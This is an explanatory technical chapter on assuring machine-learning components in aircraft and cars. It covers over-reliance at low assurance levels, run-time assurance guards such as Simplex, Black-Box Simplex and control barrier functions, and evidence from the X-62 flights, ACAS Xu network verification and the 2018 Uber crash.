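### Does a low level justify less evidence?

Certifiers have good reason to ask for less evidence at lower levels. The FAA warns that excessive demands on low-risk uses would raise costs and keep regulators from gaining the experience they need before they consider riskier ones.

A low AI level doesn't justify asking for less evidence, as the display in fog shows. A certifier can ask for less when the assurance level is low, but only if engineers have correctly judged the effect of a failure. That judgement often includes an assumption about how people will behave. For example, engineers may class an error as minor because they expect the pilot to notice it, but a complacent pilot may miss it.

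Suppose the landing network gives a dangerously wrong position once in 10,000 approaches, and the pilots catch 99% of these errors. One approach in a million then goes wrong. If years of good service make the pilots less watchful and they catch only half of the errors, the risk rises fiftyfold, to one approach in 20,000, even though the network is as accurate as before.

Engineers can test whether a low level depends on pilots checking the outputs by supposing that the pilot follows every output, including the wrong ones. For the Collins network, the result would probably still be minor, because air traffic controllers have to clear a change of altitude and other systems warn of nearby aircraft. Level D therefore seems justified even if pilots stop checking the recommendations. With the landing display, a pilot who followed a wrong output could land beside the runway. A low level for the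 display would therefore depend on the pilots' checks, and the applicant should have to show that those checks work, perhaps by planting errors in a simulator.

EASA has moved towards this view, saying in its September 2026 conference paper that the effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. It applies the idea most clearly to software tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool whose output people rely on needs qualification that matches the risk, but it may need none if someone fully and independently verifies that output. A pilot's glance at a second instrument is much less than full verification, so the same reasoning would rarely exempt a cockpit display from qualification.

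Issue 02 already had an objective that the applicant should ensure the system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance", but it is hard to use because hardly any useful system could meet it literally. Another, more practical objective is that the applicant should set thresholds and review periods to make sure that the design assumptions still hold in service. One of those assumptions could be the share of errors that pilots catch. An airline could measure this share in regular simulator sessions and report a fall before it led to an accident.

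If the share fell, the regulator might decide that the network belonged at a higher assurance level. The developer could easily add some of the missing evidence, such as tests in adverse conditions, but would find it much harder to reconstruct, years later, records of how the training data was chosen, labelled and separated. A developer who expects people to depend on a Level D product would therefore do well to keep the records required for Level C from the start.

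## How can a certified or rule-based part keep final authority over a learned one?

The monitor and conventional backup that EASA accepts for some gaps in learning assurance are a form of run-time assurance, in which a guard checks what the learned component is about to do and can block, correct or replace that action. This keeps the system safe during operation without engineers first proving the learned component correct. They instead have to prove properties of the guard and the backup, which are usually far simpler than the network.

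### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, explains it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

- The learned controller normally runs the machine. Engineers choose it for its performance, and nobody has proved it safe. (Sha's design works for any complex controller, learned or not.)
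- The fallback controller performs less well, but engineers have shown that it keeps the machine safe within a known region.
- The decision module is the guard. It monitors the machine and switches to the fallback controller before the machine can leave that region.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic Simplex architecture, in which engineers certify the fallback controller and the decision module in advance, but not the complex controller.

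Sorting a list shows the idea without any physics. A company could use a fast, complicated sorting program that nobody has verified, and check that each result is in order and contains the same items as the original list. If a result fails, a slow but proven program sorts the original list again, so the final list is always correct, no matter how often the fast program makes mistakes.

A car is harder to protect than a program that can start again from the original list, because a car can't undo its movements. If the guard switches to the fallback controller only after the car has entered an unsafe state, that controller may be unable to get it out.

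### Safe now, or safe from now on?

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. A guard that only checked whether the car had already hit something would detect no problem, even though no brakes could stop the car in time.

The guard therefore has to distinguish safe states from recoverable ones. A state of the machine, such as the car's position and speed, is safe if it breaks no safety rule at that moment. It is recoverable if the fallback controller could take over immediately and keep every later state safe. Every recoverable state is safe, but the car two feet from the wall is in a safe state that isn't recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues use "safe" to mean recoverable, so readers comparing papers have to check which meaning each one uses.

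Whether a state is recoverable depends on the fallback controller as well as the machine. A fallback that can only brake can recover from fewer states than one that can also steer around a wall.

The guard runs at regular intervals. Phan and colleagues describe a test that leaves the current controller in charge only if two conditions hold. Every state the machine could reach before the next check must be safe, and every state it could be in at the next check must be recoverable. If either condition fails, the guard switches controllers.

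An induction argument shows why this is enough:

1. The machine starts in a recoverable state.
2. Suppose it is in a recoverable state at some check. If the test passes, the machine stays safe until the next check and is recoverable when the check comes. If the test fails, the fallback controller takes over. It keeps the machine safe, and the machine is still recoverable at the next check because the fallback could simply carry on.
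3. The machine is therefore recoverable at the next check in either case. The same reasoning applies to the check after that, and so on for as long as the machine runs.

The proof about the guard doesn't depend on how the controller works, whether it is a neural network, a person or a random number generator. The proof therefore still applies after engineers retrain a network. Hobbs and colleagues list this as one of the main advantages of run-time assurance. Developers can also use a guard to keep a network from damaging its robot while it learns by trial and error, although they say researchers are still working out the best way to do this.

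The proof covers safety, not usefulness. A car with a terrible network and a perfect guard would never hit the wall, but it might brake constantly. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a guard does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller behind it.

### How far from the wall?

To see what the guard has to calculate, suppose a car is moving toward a wall at speed *v* and the guard checks it every *τ* seconds. The learned controller can accelerate at up to *a*, the fallback controller brakes at *b*, and the sensor measures the distance *d* to the wall to within an error *e*.

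If the guard leaves the learned controller in charge, the worst it can do before the next check is to accelerate as hard as possible. The car then travels *vτ* + ½*aτ*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *aτ*. Braking from that speed takes a further (*v* + *aτ*)²/(2*b*). The wall may also be closer than the sensor shows, by up to *e*. The guard must therefore take over when

*d* ≤ *vτ* + ½*aτ*² + (*v* + *aτ*)²/(2*b*) + *e*

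For example, a car with a perfect sensor might approach a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), able to accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s². A guard that checks continuously can wait until the car is 33 m from the wall before taking over. It has to take over at about 36 m if it checks every 0.1 seconds, 47 m if it checks every 0.5 seconds, and 61 m if it checks once a second.

Longer periods of unchecked control therefore require a larger safety margin, even if the network is excellent, because the guard has to allow for the worst command the network could give. A faster guard lets the network drive somewhat closer to obstacles without any improvement to the network itself.

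The guard can also be less strict if it takes the proposed command into account. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that predicts the state the command would put the machine in and tests that state. With a check every 0.5 seconds and the car 45 m from the wall, the guard would reject full acceleration, which needs 47 m, but allow the car to coast, which needs about 43 m. This works only if the car carries out the tested command until the next check.

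Engineers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the test passes, the car may switch rapidly between the network and full braking, which is unpleasant for passengers and wears out the brakes. The fallback can instead stay in control until some other condition holds, such as the car stopping completely or a person resetting the system.

For a car and a wall, a short formula describes the recoverable region. For an aircraft with many moving surfaces, engineers may be unable to calculate the region, or may find only a small part of it, which would make the guard intervene far too often. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the guard can instead simulate the fallback controller during operation. The simulation starts from the predicted state, and the guard checks that the machine reaches a small region already known to be safe, such as standing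 still. The simulation has to be quick, and its errors grow as it looks further ahead, so a larger known region helps by shortening the simulated path.

### Checking the plan instead of the planner

Even with simulation, classic Simplex needs a fallback controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that there is no direct way to build one when the machine's behaviour or its safety limits are nonlinear. Their design drops this requirement. The fallback controller can be another neural network, and it can sometimes be wrong. At each step:

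1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a plan, which is a series of commands that begins with the learned controller's command.
3. The guard simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if the machine stays safe all the way through and would stay safe forever if it kept repeating the last command. An accepted plan replaces the one the guard has stored.
4. The machine carries out the next command in the stored plan.

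Suppose the car is 45 m from the wall, and the fallback controller produces a plan to coast for half a second and then brake to a stop. The guard accepts the plan because the car would stop nearly 2 m short of the wall. Half a second later, the learned controller outputs a command to accelerate, and the fallback controller produces a plan that ends inside the wall. The guard rejects the new plan, and the car follows the rest of the stored one, braking to a stop before the wall even though both controllers were wrong at the same time.

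The proof is another induction. The machine starts with a plan that is safe forever, and the guard replaces it only with another such plan. After the machine carries out one command, the rest of the plan is still safe forever. The stored plan is therefore always safe, whatever the two controllers produce.

A guard could meet this standard by rejecting every plan, which would make the learned controller pointless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the learned controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a way to stay safe, the fallback controller always finds such a way when one exists, and the guard accepts every safe plan. Real controllers won't fully meet these conditions. The fallback controller needs no safety proof, but if it is bad at finding plans, the guard will often overrule a good learned controller.

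If wind or other disturbances affect the machine, the guard has to calculate every state they could produce instead of simulating a single future. This may take too long, so Mehmood and colleagues set a time limit, after which the machine uses the stored plan. They also suggest running the two controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash in one can't disable the guard.

The design has the machine do work that engineers would otherwise do, and it relies even more heavily on an accurate model. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this reliance a great burden because conventional control theory needs a model too. That is reasonable for a car approaching a wall, since engineers can measure how its brakes perform. In traffic, the model would have to include what other drivers might do, and there may be no plan that is safe against everything they could do.

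### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

When a Simplex guard intervenes, it replaces the learned controller's command with the fallback controller's, which for the car means full braking. A control barrier function lets the guard make a smaller change.

Engineers first choose a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The guard then requires every command to meet the condition

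ḣ ≥ −α(*h*)

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes. The function α is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. Far from the edge, *h* may therefore fall quickly. As the machine gets closer, *h* has to fall more slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so the machine can't cross.

If the learned controller's command, *u*_des, meets the condition, the guard lets it through. Otherwise, the guard finds the closest command that does, which is the *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² while meeting the condition. For many machines, this is a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly.

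For the car, *h* can be the distance left after an emergency stop, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). If α(*h*) is *h* multiplied by 1 per second, the condition limits acceleration to at most *b*(*h*/*v* − 1). The table gives this limit for a car moving at 20 m/s with the same brakes as before.

| Distance to the wall | Left over after an emergency stop | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 46.7 m | 8 m/s², more than the car can manage |
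| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² (light braking) |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

If the network commanded full acceleration at 50 m, the car would brake lightly instead. The Simplex guard that checks every 0.1 seconds would not intervene until 36 m, and would then brake at full force. Neither guard is better for every purpose, because the gentler one intervenes sooner. Engineers can adjust when it intervenes by changing α. Doubling α would let the car accelerate fully until it was about 47 m from the wall, but the braking would then have to build up faster.

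Finding *h* is the difficult part. The distance to the wall doesn't work because its rate of change depends only on the current speed, which acceleration can't change instantly. Hobbs and colleagues mention extended methods for such cases. Engineers also have to show that the machine can always carry out some command that meets the condition. For the car, full braking always meets it, but for a complicated machine, Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large region of states where such a command always exists the key challenge. They also recommend a fallback controller in case the computer finds no acceptable command.

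The condition also assumes continuous control, so a computer that updates the command every half second needs extra margin, for the same reason the Simplex guard does.

### Backup, supervision and redundancy

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, the report that defines the usage levels, lists three designs for making a system with a learned component safer:

- Backup: a simpler function without AI takes over when a monitor detects danger. It may do no more than turn off the power. Simplex belongs here.
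- Supervision: a guard keeps the learned component's output within safe limits. The limits can be fixed, or they can change with the state of the machine, as with a barrier function.
- Redundancy: several learned components do the same job, and a voter or some other method combines their answers.

A backup's effectiveness depends on the monitor that triggers it. The monitor might check for inputs unlike the training data, outputs outside a known boundary, or low confidence in the network's answer. TR 5469 gives reasons not to rely on any of these checks alone. Simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, and classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. If an output boundary ignores momentum, the backup may take over too late, because a system can still be in a safe state when it is no longer able to recover.

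Supervision has the opposite weakness. If the limits are too tight, the learned component can do little more than copy the limiter, so including it brings little or no benefit.

Redundancy differs from the other two because the rule-based voter has no answer of its own and has to choose among learned ones. Suppose three networks each misread one picture in 1,000. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on only about three pictures in a million. But if all three misread the same picture in every 10,000, perhaps because their training data had the same gap, the vote is wrong at least that often, which is more than 30 times the independent figure. Besides the different models and training data that Salay and colleagues recommend, TR 5469 suggests separate teams, labelling rules, sensors and hardware.

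*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides on the November 2022 draft, presents redundancy as the option when neither a backup nor safe limits are available. The published report is less strict and lets developers use the designs together or as alternatives. The draft's order makes more sense if the aim is to keep a rule-based part in charge, since a vote among networks doesn't do that.

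### A standard for unmanned aircraft

ASTM International has turned the Simplex idea into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as the first ASTM standard for using run-time assurance in these aircraft, and say a second version allows for other kinds of filter. They see Simplex as a near-term route to certification because the parts that engineers must check thoroughly are simple. For example, a regulator can assess a rule for climbing away from the ground without being able to assess a neural network.

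F3269 also covers aircraft with more than one fallback. A drone might need to avoid the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace, each with its own monitor and escape manoeuvre. Two monitors can trigger at once, and the best escape from one danger may lead into another. The drone can deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, but it might then climb away from a hill into forbidden airspace. A single guard that accounts for all the dangers together can find a better manoeuvre, though Hobbs and colleagues warn that it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

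Guards can also depend on each other. Phan and colleagues studied a rover with one controller for choosing destinations and another for driving. When the battery runs low, the fallback for choosing destinations sends the rover back to the last power station it visited. This is safe only if the trip back uses no more energy than the trip out. The driving fallback guarantees that but the advanced driving controller doesn't, so the two guards have to switch to their fallbacks together. If they switched independently, the rover could be stranded even though neither guard had failed.

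### What every guarantee assumes

The proofs behind these designs are about a model of a machine. Five assumptions connect them to the real one:

- The model of how the machine moves is accurate enough. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 3 m/s² instead of 6, the guard that checks every half second takes over much too late. In the worst case the car hits the wall at about 15 m/s. Engineers can assume the weaker brakes from the start, but the guard then has to take over at 84 m instead of 47.
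- The guard has trustworthy measurements. An error larger than *e* can put the car beyond recovery before the guard reacts.
- A fallback exists. A car can stop, a drone can land, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, but each of these has to be safe in the place where it happens. Stopping is no fallback for a car on a railway crossing.
- The guard is independent of the learned component. They shouldn't fail for the same reason, such as a shared power supply, and the learned component must not be able to change the guard or bypass it.
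- The guard and the fallback act on time. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 4 m at 20 m/s.

Hobbs and colleagues explain how to handle disturbances whose size engineers can bound. The guard accepts a command only if it is safe for every disturbance within the bound. This replaces the first assumption with an easier one, that the disturbances never exceed the bound, but it also makes the guard more cautious.

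Sensing problems are harder to fix when the learned component does some of the sensing. If a guard relied on the landing network's own position estimate and that estimate was wrong, it could place the aircraft in a safe corridor while the aircraft drifted towards a taxiway, so the guard needs another source of position. Radio beams would do, but the network is most useful at runways that don't have them. Satellite positioning and a map might be accurate enough to reject an estimate that is 100 m wrong, but perhaps not one that is 10 m wrong. Engineers would then need other evidence about the smaller errors.

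Current research faces the same difficulty. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for machines that use large general-purpose models. They want the learned parts to turn camera images into an explicit description of objects and their positions, which rule-based parts can then check. But they acknowledge that sensor noise and unfamiliar surroundings will cause errors in the description. They recommend that each entry include a measure of its uncertainty, and that a component report "unknown" when it can't rely on its data. The guard can then act more cautiously when the data are unreliable, provided the uncertainty measures are accurate.

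The guard can also do harm. On the F-16 fighter, an automatic system takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground, and a faulty navigation unit could in principle make such a system pull the aircraft down instead of up. Hobbs and colleagues describe checks that stop a guard from acting when its own data look wrong, for instance when a sensor stops sending or reports an impossible value. The fighter's requirements put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and one of them thought that a single false manoeuvre would make many do so.

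The guard itself therefore needs checking. A second guard would need checking too, so engineers try to keep the first one simple enough to test thoroughly or verify mathematically. Hobbs and colleagues advise leaving the guard out if a simple controller can do the job, because a guard adds cost, parts that can fail, and ways for an attacker to get in.

### Matching the design to the control

A learned component that only gives advice needs a different guard from one that steers. The table lists a reasonable guard for the landing network and another for a learned controller that might one day fly the whole approach.

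| What the learned component does | Suitable design | What happens when the guard rejects its output |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Monitoring, with a comparison against a different source | The display removes the advice and alerts the pilots |
| Makes bounded corrections | Supervision with limits | The autopilot uses the nearest allowed correction, or none |
| Has full control | Backup or a barrier function, with a proof of recoverability | The guard corrects the command or the fallback controller takes over |

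When a network only gives advice, it issues no command for a barrier function to correct. A monitor can instead compare the network's estimate with other instruments and remove the estimate from the screen if they disagree. The pilots are then the fallback controller. They have to notice that the advice is gone and be able to land or climb away without it, and no proof guarantees that they can do both.

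Fixed limits may be enough for bounded corrections. If the rest of the autopilot keeps the aircraft safe with any correction of up to 5 m, the network can't cause an accident with a 5 m correction in the wrong direction. The limit has to apply to the total correction, because a network that moved the path by only 10 cm at a time, ten times a second, could shift it by 60 m in a minute. The guard doesn't need to predict the aircraft's movements in much detail, so this is the easiest stage at which to give a network some real control.

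Giving a learned controller full control requires the whole recoverability argument. Simplex suits a machine with a fallback controller that engineers can verify in advance. When they can't verify it, Black-Box Simplex suits the machine as long as the guard has an accurate model and a fast enough computer. A barrier function suits a machine that should respond smoothly, if engineers can find a suitable *h*. Redundancy can improve the learned controller so that any of these methods intervenes less often, but it can't replace them.

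The argument also provides the test that TR 5469's table lacks for a guarded network at usage level D. The guard must handle every command the network could give, everywhere in the operating domain. If the safety case includes a step such as "the network rarely does this", safety depends partly on the network and the claim fails.

A learned controller that flew the whole approach might pass this test for most of the flight, because the fallback controller could climb away. Once the aircraft is on the ground with its engines in reverse, it can no longer climb away, so the fallback controller must be able to finish the landing using measurements that don't come from the network. If the fallback controller can't do that, the network is the sole controller for the rest of the landing.

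## Have guards made learned components safer in tests and in service?

The guard worked in most published tests, but few of those tests guarded a learned component. In the most realistic flights, the guarded controller was a human pilot. In a simulation of colliding jets, the neural networks were the fallback. The system with the longest service record is rule-based and advises pilots. These cases are still relevant because a guard's proof doesn't depend on who or what gives the commands, but each leaves part of the argument untested.

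### Fourteen tests on a fighter jet

In September 2024, pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California tried to fly a modified F-16, the X-62 VISTA, past limits that a guard was enforcing. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report 14 tests over five flights. They believe these were the first flights of a full-size fixed-wing aircraft with a guard built on a control barrier function. The X-62 can also fly under an AI pilot, and they also propose the guard for that use, but a person gave the commands in all 14 tests.

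The guard mixed the pilot's commands with those of a fallback controller that flew a level turn. The pilot had almost complete control far from any limit, and the fallback's share grew as the aircraft approached one. The limits were a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet, a boundary around the permitted airspace, and a range of 0.2 to 4 g for the load on the pilot. The pilot tried to break these limits, in one test several times over ten minutes.

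The aircraft stayed between the floor and the ceiling and never crossed the boundary, but it exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g. The guard had kept its commands within those limits, but the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than the guard's model represented. Singletary and colleagues say that a stricter limit on the commands or a fuller model would prevent this. The other limits held even though the model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind, which is encouraging.

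Fourteen successes are too few to establish reliability. Even if each test counted as an independent trial, a guard that failed 19% of such tests would still have a 5% chance of passing all 14. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that develops safety technology for robots, so a test by an independent team would be stronger evidence. A learned controller could also be harder for the guard to handle than a pilot, because software can reverse a command many times a second, which might make the guard's simple model of the controls less accurate.

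### When the networks are the fallback

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s. In this design, a guard checks plans from an unproven fallback controller. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle, and a conventional autopilot sent each one towards the opposite side, so they would have met in the middle. The fallback plans came from neural networks that compress an early version of ACAS Xu, the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu's designers had mainly studied encounters between two aircraft, and the networks sometimes gave bad advice when there were more.

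The guard had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart. For comparison, the usual threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet horizontally.

| Aircraft in the encounter | Closest distance, networks without the guard | Closest distance, networks with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In the four-aircraft case, the networks kept the aircraft safely apart on their own, but they did so by sending them on wide detours. The guard let the autopilot fly closer to a straight line and intervened only when necessary. With 15 aircraft, the guard's decisions produced a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

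This is good evidence that a guard can make an unreliable network safe to use, at least when the guard's model is right. Here the model was exactly right, because the guard checked each plan with the same simulation that moved the aircraft. Sensor errors and disturbances appeared only in a separate study with simple robots.

Computing time could also be a problem. Their laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the system chose a new action every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one at a time, it could look only about seven seconds ahead for each, but they would take almost two minutes to cross the circle. Without faster computing to check long plans, the guard would often have to fall back on a stored plan.

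### Learned controllers under guard

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated a guard on a neural network that helps an aircraft taxi. The design follows ASTM F3269, the standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. The guard kept the aircraft safe even when the network was defective. Taxiing is a favourable case for a guard, though, because an aircraft on the ground can usually stop.

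Formation flight has no such easy fallback. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, studied a hypothetical test called Have Leash. (Hobbs also led the tutorial on run-time assurance.) A network trained by trial and reward would fly an aircraft into formation behind a piloted leader. Three guards would watch it:

- a barrier-function filter that corrects the network's commands to prevent a collision or a departure from the test range
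- the test aircraft's own monitor, which disconnects experimental software if a quantity such as speed or roll rate leaves a set range
- a safety pilot, who can take control at any time

The analysis starts from losses, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and works back to the hazards that could cause them. Engineers then ask how each command between parts of the system could be dangerous. A command might come when it shouldn't, fail to come when it should, come too early or too late, or last for the wrong length of time. For example, a correction away from the lead aircraft is useless if it comes after the two aircraft have touched.

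Hobbs and colleagues found six hazards and turned each into a top-level requirement. The aircraft must:

- keep its distance from other aircraft and objects
- stay under control
- stay inside the permitted airspace
- avoid manoeuvres too violent for the pilot or the airframe
- store its data until engineers have collected it
- carry out the planned operation

The fourth requirement limits the guard as well as the network, since a violent escape maneuver could hurt the safety pilot. The last requirement rules out a guard that stays safe by never letting the network do anything. Engineers can use the list to decide what to build and test, but it can't show that the finished aircraft would be safer.

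### Proving a collision-avoidance network safe

ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that scores each option, such as "climb" or "do not descend", for each possible encounter. Engineers calculate the scores by working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. The full calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes of data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a much reduced version needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while the latest version of one widely used flight computer has 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore tried to compress the table with neural networks.

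Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two simplified systems in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. One advises pilots to climb or descend, and the other advises them to turn.

| System | Size of the table | Size of the networks | Same advice as the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend | 1.22 GB | 103 KB | 94.9% |
| Turn | 40.6 MB | 442 KB | 97.9% |

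The networks therefore disagree with the table in between 2% and 5% of cases. A disagreement may be harmless, for example if the network recommends a climb one second earlier than the table would. Simulations can't settle the matter because they cover a limited number of encounters, so Julian and Kochenderfer tried to prove that no encounter could end in a near mid-air collision:

1. They divided the possible encounters into small cells. The climb-or-descend system had 653,600.
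2. For each cell, a verification program found every piece of advice that the networks could give anywhere inside it.
3. They calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later if the pilot followed any of that advice.
4. They repeated the calculation until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If no cell in the set contained a near mid-air collision, none was possible.

The proof worked for both systems under strict assumptions. For the climb-or-descend system, it required the other aircraft to fly level but allowed the pilot's acceleration to fall outside the assumed range by up to 5 feet per second squared. For the turning system, it guaranteed that the aircraft would stay at least 1,046 feet apart if both behaved exactly as assumed, but it failed if their turn rates varied even slightly more than assumed.

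The proof also failed when pilots took three seconds to respond, when position measurements were wrong by up to 5%, and when the other aircraft was as fast as the one receiving advice. The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so a failed proof doesn't show that a collision would happen. But the failure with slow pilots revealed a real weakness. The networks advised a descent, then reversed the advice because the aircraft was still climbing, so the pilot was always following an instruction that had already been withdrawn. A simple rule against reversing twice fixed this, and the proof then succeeded.

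Christensen and colleagues use a different kind of guard, called a safety net. They compare the network's advice with the table's at every point on the table's grid and store the table's answer wherever the two differ. In flight, the system checks this list of corrections first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, however bad the network is, though a worse network needs a longer list.

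The turning system took up 4.76 mebibytes (a mebibyte is slightly more than a megabyte), and its network was right at 99.65% of the grid points. The climb-or-descend system took up 222.83 mebibytes, of which 99.4% was corrections. Both would fit in the flight computer. But Christensen and colleagues compare them with the 4 gigabytes needed for a fuller version of ACAS X, which is a much larger problem. A plain table with one byte for the best advice at each grid point would need only about 2 mebibytes for turning and 35 for climbing or descending, so the networks have not yet saved any memory over the simplest alternative on these small systems. The researchers estimate that better encoding would shrink the climb-or-descend corrections to about 20 mebibytes.

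The guarantee is also limited to the grid points, but real encounters fall between them. The safety net uses the nearest point, whereas ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), ACAS X also weights the scores by how likely the other aircraft is to be in each position. The safety net can't do either because it keeps only the best advice and discards the scores. It could therefore give different advice from ACAS X in flight, even if it were correct at every grid point.

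### A guard that engineers switched off

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. A computer was driving, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), suggests that a safety system already fitted to the car could probably have saved her.

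The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's design switched off whenever the computer was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with its own system active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but the simulated benefit was large.

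Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then delayed braking for a second because Uber had programmed it to do so to avoid braking for false alarms. The operator had been looking at a phone.

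The crash shows that a guard needs control authority. The factory system might have detected the danger in time, but Uber's setting would have prevented it from braking. The crash is an imperfect test of guards for learned components, though, because engineers had programmed some of the faulty behaviour, including the delay.

Some newer cars run a conventional system alongside a learned one. In January 2026 Nvidia described its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end network that does the main driving, with a parallel conventional system as a safeguard. The driver must also supervise the car. If these cars crash less than others, the network, the conventional system and the driver could each be the reason. Nvidia could separate their effects by recording each time the conventional system overruled the network and simulating what the car would have done otherwise.

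### Seeing the same thing wrongly

A guard can't correct a mistake that it shares, such as an error in the landing network's estimate of the aircraft's position when the guard relies on that same estimate. This can happen even between parts that aren't learned. In the formation test, the filter needs both aircraft's positions to prevent a collision and to keep the aircraft on the test range. Hobbs and colleagues list a loss of satellite positioning as a possible cause of both hazards, so a single failure could disable both protections. Small position errors matter too. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for errors of 5%, they found that many cells could produce both "strong left" and "strong right", and they could no longer rule out advice that kept switching until the aircraft met.

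Engineers usually recommend giving the guard its own sensors, and Volvo's simulations suggest that this could have worked in Tempe. But the same case shows that separate sensors can interfere with each other, so engineers have to design the two systems to work side by side. The formation test has another safeguard, a safety pilot who can look out of the window because the plan allows flights only in daylight and good visibility.

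Engineers can also make the guard allow for errors of known size. In the robot study by Mehmood and colleagues, doing this took the guard only about 1.5 milliseconds for seven robots whose positions and speeds were uncertain. But allowing for such errors doesn't help when the sensors miss a pedestrian completely, because the guard adds margins only around detected objects.

### Intervening when nothing is wrong

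The best evidence about needless intervention comes from TCAS, the rule-based collision-avoidance system that airliners have carried since the 1990s. Katz and colleagues report a modelling estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its advice. It also produces many nuisance alerts, especially near busy airports, where some pilots are already keeping their distance by sight. These alerts distract pilots and can make them trust the system less, and the guard loses much of its value if pilots stop following its advice.

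TCAS is made of if-then rules, but its developers have still found it hard to reduce nuisance alerts. Changing one rule can affect the alert rate and the collision risk in ways that are difficult to predict, so even a small change needs long analysis. A rule-based guard for crowded airspace may therefore be hard to understand even though people wrote it, unlike a simple rule against hitting a wall.

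The developers of ACAS X deal with the problem by assigning a large penalty to a collision and a small one to an alert. A computer then finds the advice that best balances the two. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, for example, it may be better to wait until it is clear which one will pass above. The developers still have to choose the penalties. Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerts in their turning system and retrained the networks. They could then prove the system safe with more variation in the turn rates, but it alerted pilots more often.

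The F-16 flights had a similar trade-off. The guard began to act quite far from the altitude floor, and when the pilot kept pushing against the limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth between pilot and guard. The researchers decided against a stronger guard, which would have made the flight smoother but taken more control from the pilot.

A better fallback controller can reduce false alarms without making the system less safe, because the guard can safely wait longer before intervening if the escape is more effective. A more selective guard can also help, as it did in the simulation with four F-16s. The delay in Uber's software was a much worse solution because it reduced false alarms by postponing every emergency response, including the necessary ones.

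### Hazards nobody listed

During some of the F-16 tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The guard enforced limits on height, position and load, but none connected to speed, and its model left out the equation for how speed changes. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and on the angle at which its wings meet the air. A pilot was on board to notice the problem, but a learned controller might have carried on, and the guard would not have intervened over the loss of speed.

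Uber's software had a similar gap, because its designers had not planned for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing.

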